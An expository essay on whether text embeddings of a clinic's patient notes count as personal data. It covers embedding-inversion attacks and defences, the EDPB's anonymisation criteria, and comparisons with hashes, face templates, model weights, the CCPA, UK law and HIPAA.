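*Eguard* (2024) replaces the fixed rule with a network trained to keep the information a task needs and remove the information an inverter uses. Its evaluation includes an attacker who has the same defence and trains on defended vectors, which is the right kind of test. A network trained for one embedding model worked poorly with another, so the clinic would have to retrain and retest the network whenever it changed embedding models.

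### Encrypted and disguised search

With homomorphic encryption, host B could compare an encrypted query with encrypted vectors and return encrypted scores that only the clinic can read. The results nearly match those of ordinary search, but the computation is far slower. If B compares the query with every record and returns all the scores, it does not learn which records matched. Faster designs often let B see which records a search returns, and that pattern can reveal the records' subjects.

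Encryption protects the vectors from B and from a thief who lacks the key, but not from C, which needs readable vectors for its study and would have to receive the key. The EDPB accepts that encryption can support anonymisation by limiting access, but distinguishes the two because encryption is meant to be reversible.

Feng and colleagues instead disguised the contents of the store. Their method, SHAQ, has a language model write questions that a user might ask to find a document. SHAQ then groups the questions by meaning, picks ten varied ones and stores their vectors in random order in place of the document's. The owner keeps a private list linking each question to its document.

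They tested SHAQ on ten collections, with documents cut to 32 tokens. Search quality fell by about 4% on average and by 18% in the worst case. They measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between the reconstruction and the document from 0 to 1.

| What the attacker faced | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.91 |
| Noise of 0.01, attack not retrained | 0.40 |
| SHAQ, attacker unaware of it | 0.27 |
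| SHAQ, attacker who knows the method | 0.34 |

The questions themselves score an average of 0.28 against their documents, so an attacker who rebuilt every question perfectly would score about the same as Vec2Text's 0.27. That score therefore does not mean that Vec2Text failed. SHAQ protects only the information in a document that its questions leave out.

Ten questions about a note as short as Ms Varga's would probably leave out very little. In the collection with the shortest texts, the ten questions together contained 80% of a document's tokens. One question about her note might well be "Does Ines Varga need an appointment with Dr Holm about her knee?" The clinic would still need redaction to keep names out of the questions, and it would have to store 500,000 vectors instead of 50,000.

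### Three criteria for anonymity

The EDPB's draft guidelines offer three criteria for testing whether a dataset is anonymous. The criteria apply to the data as a holder would receive it, whatever technique the controller used.

A dataset meets No Record Isolation if it contains no unique combination of values relating to one individual. A record here means everything in the dataset known to concern the same person, so it may cover several rows. The more a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique.

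No Linkage is met if nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset, according to *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026) by the Irish law firm William Fry. A match based on probability also counts as linkage, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). In one EDPB example, a board-game shop removes customers' names from its sales records, then checks whether the purchases match the collections that players list on a public website.

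The No Inference criterion is met if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the dataset rather than on general knowledge. The criterion is violated if C learns from the vectors that Ms Varga had knee surgery, but not if C learns that people with knee trouble prefer mornings and guesses that some other knee patient does too.

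The EDPB suggests telling these cases apart by producing the data twice, once with the person's records and once without. If the conclusion can be drawn only when those records are included, it came from them. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison.

A controller can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, the controller ignores differences between holders and checks whether anyone could identify a person. This is cautious and may lead the controller to treat data as personal when it is legally anonymous. Under the contextual approach, the controller assesses what each relevant holder could realistically do. This follows the legal test more closely, but the controller may overlook something that a holder knows or can do. The EDPB suggests that controllers may start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if they find a weakness.

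Data that meets all three criteria can be considered anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis but may still be anonymous. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, so the survey fails No Record Isolation, but nothing in the answers could identify the person who gave them.

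### Applying the criteria to group C's copy

On the simplified approach, the clinic's options compare as follows.

| Criterion | Names left in | Names left in, noise of 0.01 | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No Linkage | Fails | Fails | Probably fails for some patients |
| No Inference | Fails | Fails | Probably fails for some patients |

Almost any list of 1,536 numbers is unique, so all three versions fail the first criterion. Noise makes this slightly worse, because two identical notes, such as "[Patient] cancelled", have the same vector until the clinic adds different noise to each. As with the cinema survey, the uniqueness matters only if someone can use it to identify a person.

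If the names are left in, C can test a name against the vectors or recover it by inversion, then match it to a staff directory or a social-media profile. Noise of 0.01 makes full reconstruction harder but does little to stop C from testing guesses. The EDPB warns that noisy data can leak in unexpected ways, which makes it hard to know when there is enough noise to prevent linkage. The contextual approach does not make either version anonymous, because C can buy the tools it needs.

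Even with the names removed, other details might identify a patient. The EDPB considers linkage unlikely when information has not been recorded elsewhere and does not correlate with other records of the same person. Appointment notes don't fit that description well, because the hospital that operated on Ms Varga's knee has its own record of the operation. Someone with access to both could probably match some of the notes to hospital records.

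Under the contextual approach, the clinic would ask whether C could get such records and whether anyone at C knows the patients. The case that the data is anonymous is good if C is a research group in another country with a secure copy and no access to local health records, but weaker if C is a university department across the street, some of whose staff are patients at the clinic. Either way, the clinic should first remove the notes that stand out, such as the only one to mention a rare disease, because the data as a whole is anonymous only if every individual in it is protected.

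If the clinic did all that and then added noise, C would have a serious argument that the vectors were anonymous in its hands. Most of the protection would come from what the clinic had left out of the text, and the noise would be a safety margin. Alternatively, the clinic could run the clustering itself and give C only the size and general subject of each large cluster. This information is usually much harder to trace to individuals than 50,000 separate vectors.

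### Running the test and writing it up

The clinic should test the exact file it plans to hand over and decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack. Recovering a patient's name together with a health complaint would be one sensible criterion. A low BLEU score is poor evidence that the attack failed, because a reconstruction can get most words wrong and still contain both the name and the complaint.

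A small sample cannot show that every patient is safe. If the testers attack 1,000 randomly chosen notes and identify nobody, the attack could still succeed on up to 0.3% of all notes at the 95% confidence level, or 150 of the 50,000. Testing guesses against all the vectors takes little computing, so the testers should do that for every patient and use the slower attacks on a sample that includes the most unusual notes. They should also repeat the guesses with the patient's own notes removed, to see which matches would appear without them.

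The EDPB expects controllers to document the anonymisation and its testing, and to keep that documentation afterwards. For the clinic's vectors, a useful test report would record:

- **The data:** the embedding model, the changes made to the text and the vectors with their settings, and the loss in search or clustering quality.
- **The attacks:** at least one inverter trained on vectors with the same protection, a simple word predictor, guessed sentences, and matching against other datasets.
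- **The access assumed:** whether the attacker could query the embedding model, knew the protection method, had some of the original notes or knew some of the patients.
- **The results:** the average success rate, how it compares with plain guessing, and the patients who fared worst, with the reason in each case.
- **The conclusion:** the holders for whom the clinic considers the data anonymous, and the facts on which that depends.
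- **The next test:** a fixed date, and the events that would bring it forward, such as a leak, a new recipient or a better attack.

The date of a test matters because attacks can improve. In 2023, a tester using Vec2Text would have found that noise of 0.01 reduced BLEU to about 10. By August 2026, Wang and colleagues' attack scored 49 at the same noise level. A clinic that had shared its vectors because of the first result would need to know who still had a copy.

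## How the law treats other data derived from personal data

No court has ruled on embedding inversion, so anyone advising the clinic has to argue partly by analogy. Courts and regulators have dealt with four other products of personal data: hashes, face templates, opinions about people, and language model weights. A lawyer could use these to support almost any answer about vectors, so this section examines how far each comparison holds.

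### Hashes and pseudonyms

A hash function turns data into a fixed-length number, and the same input always gives the same number. Companies hash email addresses and phone numbers so that they can match customers between lists without listing the addresses or phone numbers themselves. An embedding model likewise turns text into numbers that mean nothing to a reader, and anyone with the model can repeat the calculation.

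In July 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies not to claim that hashing makes personal information anonymous. One reason is that an attacker can often reverse a hash by guessing. There are at most a billion nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a computer can hash them all in seconds and look for the one that matches.

A hash can also do harm even if nobody reverses it. Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers through their phones, hashed each phone's hardware address before storing it. The hash stayed the same from visit to visit, so Nomi could still follow the phone. In a later case, the FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp had sent Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook then learned who was seeking counselling.

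The FTC warning is a staff statement, not a rule, and it concerns what companies tell their customers. An American company that calls its vectors "anonymous" would be taking the same risk. The FTC staff consider data anonymous only if it can never be associated with a person, a stricter standard than the GDPR's, which tolerates an insignificant risk of identification.

To prevent guessing, the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) require pseudonyms to be made with a secret that the people handling the data don't have, such as a cryptographic key or a private table of random numbers. If the clinic replaced each patient's name with an ordinary hash of the name, anyone who knew the names could hash them and find the records. The EDPB's later draft on anonymisation lists easily reversed pseudonyms among the cases where data is obviously not anonymous.

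By that standard, embedding is a poor way to pseudonymise a note, because it uses no secret. Anyone can buy access to the model. The random record numbers in host B's store are good pseudonyms, but each is stored with a vector that the clinic computed from the patient's name. The EDPB considers all the data, not only the pseudonym, when it asks whether someone could attribute a record to a person. The clinic therefore can't safely describe B's store even as pseudonymised. This matters because pseudonymisation can help a controller justify a new use of data or show that its security is adequate.

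These guidelines are also a draft and predate the CJEU's judgment in *SRB*. The EDPB was still working on them in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). They describe pseudonymised data as personal even when somebody else holds the key. That description is hard to reconcile with *SRB* if the description is read without the usual qualification about realistic means of identification.

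Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, suggested a way to reconcile the guidelines with the case law as it then stood. She separates two questions: whether a record is distinguishable from others, and whether the information that would identify the person is available to the holder. Anyone who claims that data is anonymous has to show that this information is not available. A vector is nearly always distinguishable, so the argument is about whether the identifying information is available. For an ordinary pseudonym, that depends on who can get the key, but when a vector is made from a note that names someone, the commercially available embedding model offers a second way to get the name.

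A vector of a freely written note reveals much more than a hash would, because it shows how close a guess is to the original text. Vec2Text relies on this. Changing one letter of a text changes its hash completely, so an attacker who has guessed all but one word of Ms Varga's note can't tell from the hash that the guess is close, and there are far too many possible notes to try them all. The difference is smaller for a template such as "[name] cancelled", where the attacker can try every name.

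The hash is worse in another respect, because it links a patient's records. Her patient number has the same hash in all of them, as each phone did in Nomi's data. Ms Varga's next appointment note, by contrast, will have a different vector. But some recommendation services keep a single vector for each customer, averaged from everything the customer has read or bought. If that vector stays attached to the customer between visits, the service can single the customer out without inverting it. In a similar example from the EDPB, an advertising company recognises people across websites by a code derived from their devices. The company never learns their names, but it identifies them, because it decides which adverts each one sees.

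### Face templates

Face-recognition software reduces a photograph to a template, usually a vector of a few hundred numbers. Two photographs of the same person get similar vectors. In technical terms, this is the closest of the four comparisons. Text embeddings and face templates both come from neural networks trained to place similar inputs near each other, and programs compare both by distance or angle.

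The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using it to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies. According to the regulation's preamble, a photograph does not automatically count as biometric data. The law can therefore apply stricter rules to derived data, such as numbers computed from a photograph, than to the data it came from.

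Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 similarly covers scans of face geometry and any information based on them that is used to identify a person, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared". A company must get a written release before it collects such data and must publish a schedule for destroying it. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since an August 2024 amendment, repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as one violation for damages.

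In *Zellmer v Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a vector made from Clayton Zellmer's face fell outside the Illinois law because it could not identify him. Mr Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. To suggest whom to tag, Facebook computed a vector called a "face signature" for each face in a photograph and compared it with the templates it stored for users. On the evidence before the court, Mr Zellmer's signature existed for a fraction of a second, and nobody could turn it back into information about his face.

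*Zellmer* offers limited support to a company that wants to treat its text vectors as harmless. The court relied on a factual finding that nobody could reverse the signatures, but Morris and colleagues have shown that short texts can be recovered from their vectors. Facebook also discarded the signatures immediately, while host B will keep the clinic's vectors for years.

The comparison fails mainly because a face template is made to identify a person, while the clinic's embeddings are made to find out what a note is about. The vector leads to Ms Varga only because the receptionist typed her name. The biometric rules therefore don't cover the clinic's vectors, though Article 9 still applies to them as health data. The Illinois law also excludes writing samples and information captured from patients in a health care setting.

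Some text embeddings are designed to identify people. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera-Soto et al., 2021) describes a model trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same author, whatever their topic. Using such a model to identify anonymous reviewers from their prose would be like using face recognition to identify people in photographs. Writing style is arguably a behavioural characteristic, so the GDPR's biometric rules might well apply.

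### Opinions and inferences

A vector can also be seen as an assessment, since it records where a model places a text relative to the other texts it could have received. The CJEU has considered human assessments in two cases that support different conclusions.

In *YS* (2014), three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the internal memos in which officials had analysed their applications. The CJEU held that the facts about the applicants in the memos were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. The right of access lets people check whether data about them is accurate and have it corrected. An applicant who disagrees with the legal analysis can't have it corrected in that way and has to challenge the decision instead.

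*YS* is a weak basis for excluding vectors. The argument for relying on it is that a vector resembles the analysis in that case, because Ms Varga could hardly check 1,536 numbers for mistakes. But an official's legal reasoning can be separated from the facts of the case, which were still protected in *YS*, whereas a vector of her note encodes the facts in it. Three years later, in *Nowak*, the CJEU treated an examiner's comments as personal data despite the awkward consequences for access and correction.

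Two later cases concern sensitive facts that can be inferred from data but are not stated in it. *OT* (2022) was about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The CJEU held that publishing a partner's name falls under the rules for sensitive data because it can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders placed with an online pharmacy are health data even if the seller can infer only with some probability that the medicine is for the customer.

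These cases are relevant to predictions made from a vector without recovering any text. If research group C finds that a record lies in the middle of a cluster about addiction, and can tell that the record is Ms Varga's, C holds health data about her, even if her note never mentions addiction and C's clusters are sometimes wrong. In both cases, though, the holder already knew who the person was. The cases therefore help to decide how strictly the law treats a vector that is personal data, but are little help in deciding whether a vector is personal data.

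Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European law gives people a fair amount of control over the data they provide, but very little over what organisations infer from it. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy, damage reputations, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and how reliable the data and method are. The person affected could then challenge the inference.

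The GDPR contains no such right. If it did, and the clinic used clusters of vectors to predict which patients would miss appointments and gave those patients worse slots, it would have to show that the predictions worked. The proposal would do little about embedding inversion, where the danger is that an outsider learns something true.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, behaviour, abilities and similar traits. In a 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded that consumers can ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them itself or drew them from public records. The business must disclose the inferences but may keep its algorithm secret. California's courts give weight to the Attorney General's opinions but are not bound by them.

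The condition about profiles helps sort embeddings. Bonta contrasts profiling with working out a customer's nine-digit postal code only to deliver a parcel. A shop that embeds a complaint so that its staff can find similar ones is closer to the postal code example. Turning a customer's whole purchase history into a vector to predict what she will buy next looks much more like profiling. The complaint's vector may still be personal information, but for some reason other than being an inference.

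### The weights of a language model

The weights of a language model are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the training text often includes personal data. Regulators have argued about whether the weights contain that data. Lawyers will be tempted to borrow from this debate when they consider embeddings, since both weights and embeddings are long lists of numbers derived from text.

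Hamburg's data-protection authority took the most permissive position. Its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, holds that a language model stores no personal data, so merely storing the model is not processing under the GDPR. The authority's reason is that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). People can still exercise their rights over the inputs and outputs of a system built on the model. Denmark's authority also holds that models contain no personal data, according to the law firm MoFo's *Do LLMs store personal data?* (2024).

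The EDPB did not adopt Hamburg's blanket position in its Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. According to the French authority's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026), the EDPB wants authorities to assess each model separately. A model designed to produce information about the people in its training data contains personal data. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that anyone could identify those people from the weights or extract their data by querying the model. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

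The CNIL turns the EDPB's test into a procedure. The developer first looks for signs that the model has memorised its training data, such as names and addresses in the data, duplicated passages, rare cases, and a large number of weights relative to the amount of text. If there are any, as there usually will be, the developer attacks the model with increasingly difficult methods. The CNIL warns that a model that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. The developer also has to consider someone who gets hold of the weights directly, even if the public can reach the model only through an interface.

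Veale, Binns and Edwards had already made the underlying argument in *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), which discusses attacks that recover training data by combining a model with other facts about the people in the training data. In one experiment, the model chose doses of an anticoagulant, and attackers who knew some demographic details of the patients it was trained on could work out their genetic markers. Veale, Binns and Edwards compare a model open to such attacks with pseudonymised data, with the other facts serving as the key. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which can memorise both passages of text and facts about people, and memorise more as they grow.

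The analogy of Veale and colleagues suits embeddings better than most models, because the clinic's list matching record numbers to notes is literally a key, and an attacker needs no prior facts about the patient to invert a vector.

Rules for model weights can't simply be applied to vectors, because a model's weights summarise far more text than a vector does. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

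| | Vector of one clinic note | Llama 3, 8-billion-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of source text | 30 | about 15 trillion |
| Numbers computed from them | 1,536 | about 8 billion |
| Numbers per token | about 51 | about 0.0005 |

The vector has roughly 100,000 times as many numbers per token of source text as a language model has weights per token of training text. A language model can't keep more than a small fraction of its training text, and an attacker has to find out which passages it memorised. The clinic's vector only has to represent one note, and it has ample capacity to do so. The attacker also knows that each vector represents one note, whereas no group of weights in a language model belongs to a particular document.

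The EDPB's draft on anonymisation supports this distinction. The EDPB discusses AI models alongside aggregate data, as representations of correlations in the original information. As a rule of thumb, it considers identification more likely to succeed against separate records with many detailed attributes than against aggregates. A vector database is a collection of separate records. So even if the Hamburg authority were right about weights, its reasoning would not cover B's store, because each vector there has a direct and targeted association with one patient's note. Likewise, proof that vectors can be inverted doesn't show that weights contain personal data. The CNIL cautions against automatically applying its criteria for models to other kinds of anonymisation.

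The 2025 paper *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* makes this distinction less clear. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that standard language models are almost certainly injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different internal states. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the exact prompt from the states, one token at a time. They contrast their result with the Hamburg authority's position and conclude that a user's text has no automatic privacy once it enters such a model.

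The Hamburg authority, however, was discussing weights, which are fixed in training before any user types a word. The proof concerns activations, the temporary numbers that a model computes while it reads a particular prompt. An organisation that stores activations, for example by caching them to save computing time, should treat them much like the prompts. The result doesn't help anyone extract training data from the weights.

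A text embedding is closer to an activation than to a weight, because the model computes it from one text. But the proof only partly applies to embeddings. SipIt needs the model's weights and the state at every position in the prompt, while a customer of an embedding service gets no weights and only one vector, often an average over all positions. Every text could also have its own vector without there being a practical way to recover the text from it. For embeddings, the Vec2Text experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

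If Provider A fine-tuned its embedding model on the clinic's notes, it would have to assess the new weights under the EDPB's opinion as well as protect the vectors. The CNIL includes fine-tuning on personal data among its signs of memorisation.

### California's "abstract digital formats"

While European authorities were debating model weights, California amended its privacy statute through Assembly Bill 1008, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025. The bill added a list of formats in which personal information can exist. The list includes paper documents, vinyl records and "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems that can output personal information.

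The bill doesn't mention embeddings, but its list of formats is not exhaustive, and a vector from which someone can recover most of a short text is much like a compressed file. A company in California would therefore struggle to argue that a vector can't be personal information because it is only numbers.

A business could still argue that its vectors are not personal information, because the amendment did not change the CCPA's basic test. The information must still identify or relate to a particular consumer or household, or be reasonably capable of being linked to one. An abstract format does not by itself make the vector of a product manual personal information. The amendment's wording on AI systems refers to what a system is capable of outputting, which is closer to the EDPB's test for models than to the Hamburg authority's.

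The CCPA also gives contracts a larger role than the EDPB does. Data counts as deidentified if no one can reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the data unlinked, commit publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract to do the same. The contract isn't enough if the data fails the first requirement. If a shop embedded complaints with the customers' names in them, the embeddings would probably fail it.

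The act applies to businesses above certain sizes and exempts medical information already covered by state or federal health-privacy law. If the clinic were in California, it would consult those laws instead.

### The UK's motivated intruder

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU. In guidance on anonymisation published in March 2025, its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts that the same information can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's. To judge the risk of identification, it recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder will search the internet, read public records and question people who might know more. The ICO does not normally assume that the intruder is a skilled hacker or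 will commit burglary.

It is debatable whether such a person could invert an embedding, but someone reasonably competent could probably run the published attack code on a rented machine. Testing guessed sentences, as Ms Varga's former colleague did, takes even less skill. Unlike the standard intruder, he already knew her, but a clinic can hardly ignore the risk from patients' acquaintances.

Unlike the GDPR, section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller that de-identified it. A research group in the UK could argue that, because the law forbids it to recover the names of the clinic's patients, inverting the embeddings is not a means it is reasonably likely to use.

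The group's argument depends on the clinic having de-identified the notes. The act treats data as de-identified only if nobody can attribute it to a specific person without more information. If the clinic embedded the notes with the names in them, it may never have de-identified them, in which case the offence would not apply. The argument would be stronger if the clinic had removed the names first.

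### The clinic's notes under US health-privacy law

If the clinic were in the United States and billed insurers electronically, as most clinics do, the federal health-privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) would apply to it. HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify health information, after which the clinic could share it freely.

Under the "safe harbor" method, a clinic must remove 18 kinds of identifiers for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and all parts of dates except the year. The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could identify a patient from what remains. In *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies the same list to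 free text and form fields.

Applied to Ms Varga's note, the checklist removes surprisingly little:

| Part of the note | Safe harbor |
|---|---|
| "Ines Varga" | Must go |
| "knee still swollen after surgery" | May stay |
| "asks for Dr Holm" | May stay, because the list does not cover the names of doctors |
| "mornings only" | May stay |
| "call her daughter's number to confirm" | May stay, because the note gives neither the name nor the number |

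This is a lighter test than the EDPB's, under which the remaining details might still single her out. The checklist is stricter about names in one way, because any note in which the redaction software missed a name would not qualify.

The clinic would find it hard to defend treating a vector as de-identified just because it contains no names. The last item on HIPAA's list of identifiers is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. HIPAA does allow a clinic to assign a code for finding the patient again later, but only if the code is not derived from information about the patient. HHS has explained that this rules out an ordinary hash of a name or record number. A vector computed from a note that names the patient is also derived from information about her, and it holds more information that an attacker could use than a hash does. The clinic should therefore redact the notes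 before embedding them.

HHS does not treat a clinic's awareness of re-identification studies, by itself, as actual knowledge that someone would use those methods on the clinic's data. A clinic that has read about Vec2Text could still use the safe harbor for vectors of properly redacted notes. The position is different if the clinic's own tests have identified a patient.

Under the second method, an expert must find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical threshold. The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they can get, so this method resembles the EDPB's contextual approach. It suits vectors better than the checklist, which regulators wrote with tables and documents in mind, because the expert can run attacks on the vectors. HHS says experts sometimes limit their conclusions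 to a fixed period, which would be sensible for embeddings because attacks on them keep improving.

If neither method works, the clinic can still give researchers a "limited data set". This may include dates and towns but no names, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. The data remains protected health information. Group C could probably do its clustering under such an agreement, again with vectors of redacted notes.

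HIPAA is clearer than EU law about database host B. In *Guidance on HIPAA & Cloud Computing* (2016), HHS treats a company that stores encrypted patient records for a clinic as a "business associate", roughly the equivalent of a processor, even if the company has no key and so can't read them. B stores unencrypted vectors computed from named notes, so it has an even weaker case for being exempt. It would need a business associate agreement with the clinic and would be directly subject to HIPAA's security rules.

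## Whether embeddings should carry the same duties as their source text

Morris and colleagues want embeddings to get "the same precautions as raw data", but the GDPR has no category of raw data, and its duties depend on whether information is personal. If it is, the controller needs a legal basis for using it and the people concerned have rights over it, whether it is stored as a readable note or as an embedding of 1,536 numbers.

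The GDPR, however, scales precautions to the risk. Article 24 requires measures that suit the nature and purposes of the processing and the likelihood and severity of harm. Articles 25 and 32 set similar standards for a system's design and security, and let the controller consider cost and the state of the art. Article 35 requires an impact assessment only when the processing is likely to pose a high risk.

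The clinic can therefore accept that its vectors are personal data and still ask whether they need the same protection as the notes. Vectors made from short notes with names in them need nearly the same protection, since a thief could probably recover most of the names. If the clinic also embedded each ten-page psychiatric report as a single vector, a thief might learn from the vector that a report was about psychosis but would probably not recover its wording. The clinic could then reasonably protect these vectors less strictly than the reports, but not leave them unprotected.

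### Four premises

The argument for equal treatment has four premises:

1. Someone who holds the vectors can recover the text.
2. Recovering the text harms the people it describes.
3. Attacks improve, while stored vectors stay the same.
4. People who hold vectors wrongly assume that they are safe.

There is good evidence that attackers can recover short passages from their embeddings if they can query the embedding model. The evidence is much weaker for long documents embedded whole and for models that their owners keep private, which is an objection to a rule that all embeddings carry the same duties as their source text. The best reply is that most search systems embed short chunks with public models, so most operate under the conditions that favour an attacker.

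Harm depends on what the text is about and who reads it. A stranger who perfectly reconstructs "Fire alarm test, Tuesday at ten" harms nobody, but Ms Varga's former colleague can harm her by matching a guessed sentence to her note, without reconstructing anything. If a regulator based duties on the rate of exact reconstruction, those duties would be too strict for the fire alarm notice and too lenient for Ms Varga's note.

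Attacks have improved, which matters most for copies that the clinic can't delete or replace, such as stolen ones. This improvement therefore supports strict rules on sharing and publishing vectors more than it supports strict rules on keeping them.

The size of a vector also limits how much attacks can improve. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes about 136,000 bits to specify an arbitrary text of 8,192 tokens, but a vector of 1,536 numbers holds only about 49,000 bits. Many long texts must therefore share a vector. Real writing is much more predictable than a random string of tokens, so the limit on recovering it is looser than these figures suggest.

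*The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) describes a conversation that data-protection lawyers often have with data scientists. The scientists assume that a project involves no personal data because they have encrypted the data or removed the identifiers. The lawyers answer that the data is still personal if the team has the key or could reasonably get it. Someone who sees only a list of decimals could easily make the same mistake, and OpenAI's advice that customers may share their embeddings online won't correct it. These anecdotes don't show how common the mistake is, however, and a clear warning from the provider might correct it with less burden than a new legal duty.

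Together, the premises make a good case for protecting the clinic's vectors about as well as its notes, but not for taking the same precautions with every embedding.

### The law of everything

A broader worry is that if lists of numbers count as personal data, hardly anything will fall outside data protection law. Purtova made this argument about personal data in general. She argues that because information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect alone, even weather data could plausibly qualify in a world full of sensors, where a system might use it to assess or influence people.

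The problem is the duties that come with the label "personal data". A law against theft only requires people not to steal, but the GDPR requires controllers to keep doing things, such as defining purposes, checking accuracy and demonstrating compliance. Purtova expects that if these duties applied to nearly all information, nobody could meet them. Companies would buy certificates and trust marks that look like compliance, and overloaded authorities would enforce the law selectively. She compares this to legal philosopher Lon Fuller's story about a ruler who made it a crime to cough or sneeze in his presence.

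Purtova's argument gives little support for exempting embeddings. She welcomes the broad definition of personal data for now, and warns about a future in which everything is data. She also doubts that a database should be exempt because its owner lacks the tools to identify people, when the owner could rent them. Her example in 2018 was IBM's Watson. Today the owner could rent graphics processors to train a model that recovers text from embeddings.

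For the longer term, she considers three options. Lawmakers could narrow the definition, keep it broad but match the duties to the risk, or drop the distinction between personal and other data and require some assessment of all automated processing. The second option is the most relevant to the dispute about vectors, and she acknowledges that the GDPR already does this in part. She calls the GDPR's duties "non-scalable", which is too strong for security measures, since Article 32 explicitly ties them to risk. The term is fairer for duties such as having a legal basis, which apply to every controller of personal data.

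*Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023), a reply to Purtova, argues that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless. Embeddings support this view, since the vector of Ms Varga's note is personal data because the note is, while the vector of the fire alarm entry isn't. Treating her vector as personal data mostly extends the law to another copy of information it already covered.

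### The incentive to store vectors instead of text

If vectors and text carry the same duties, the clinic may see little reason to keep the notes on its own machines. It could upload them to host B with the vectors and avoid having to look up each result. A rule meant to protect patients might then give more suppliers readable copies of their notes.

Businesses make the same complaint about anonymisation and pseudonymisation generally. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, in the newsletter digidata (2026), argues that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, controllers will go on processing personal data in messier and less transparent ways. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, says companies often can't tell whether pseudonymisation is worth the considerable effort, or whether the authorities will recognise it as effective. IAB Europe (2025), which represents online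 advertisers, told the EDPB that its draft on pseudonymisation set "a very high bar".

The law can reward a precaution without declaring the data anonymous. *Less permission, more math* (Rijo, 2026) reports that IAB Europe wants regulators to count privacy technology in a company's favour when they set fines and when they weigh its legitimate interests against people's rights. Article 83 already requires authorities to consider a company's technical measures when they decide on a fine. The EDPB also accepts that anonymising data immediately and deleting the original can help a controller that relies on legitimate interests.

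Keeping the notes away from B is worthwhile in any case. A thief could use readable notes at once, but would have to run an attack to recover text from vectors, and the result would be incomplete. The clinic can consider that difference when it assesses the risk.

Exempting all vectors would also encourage the wrong precaution. Removing names before embedding protects patients much better than the embedding itself does, but the clinic would no longer have a legal reason to remove the names. Companies with data to sell would have good reason to embed it. PPC Land points out that advertising companies already have a strong commercial incentive to show that their data is anonymous, because they would then escape the GDPR.

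In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), Berjon opposes the Commission's proposed definition of personal data. He warns that large amounts of advertising data would formally stop being personal, although hostile buyers further down the chain of data brokers could still exploit it. Similarly, if vectors were exempt, a broker could embed a set of complaints, sell the vectors as non-personal data and leave the buyer to reconstruct the text.

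### Different holders

Under *SRB*, the same vectors can be personal data for the clinic and anonymous for someone else. The same is true of readable text, such as the comments that Deloitte received. A holder-by-holder test is therefore compatible with a general rule that treats vectors like text, as long as one compares the vectors and the text in the same holder's hands.

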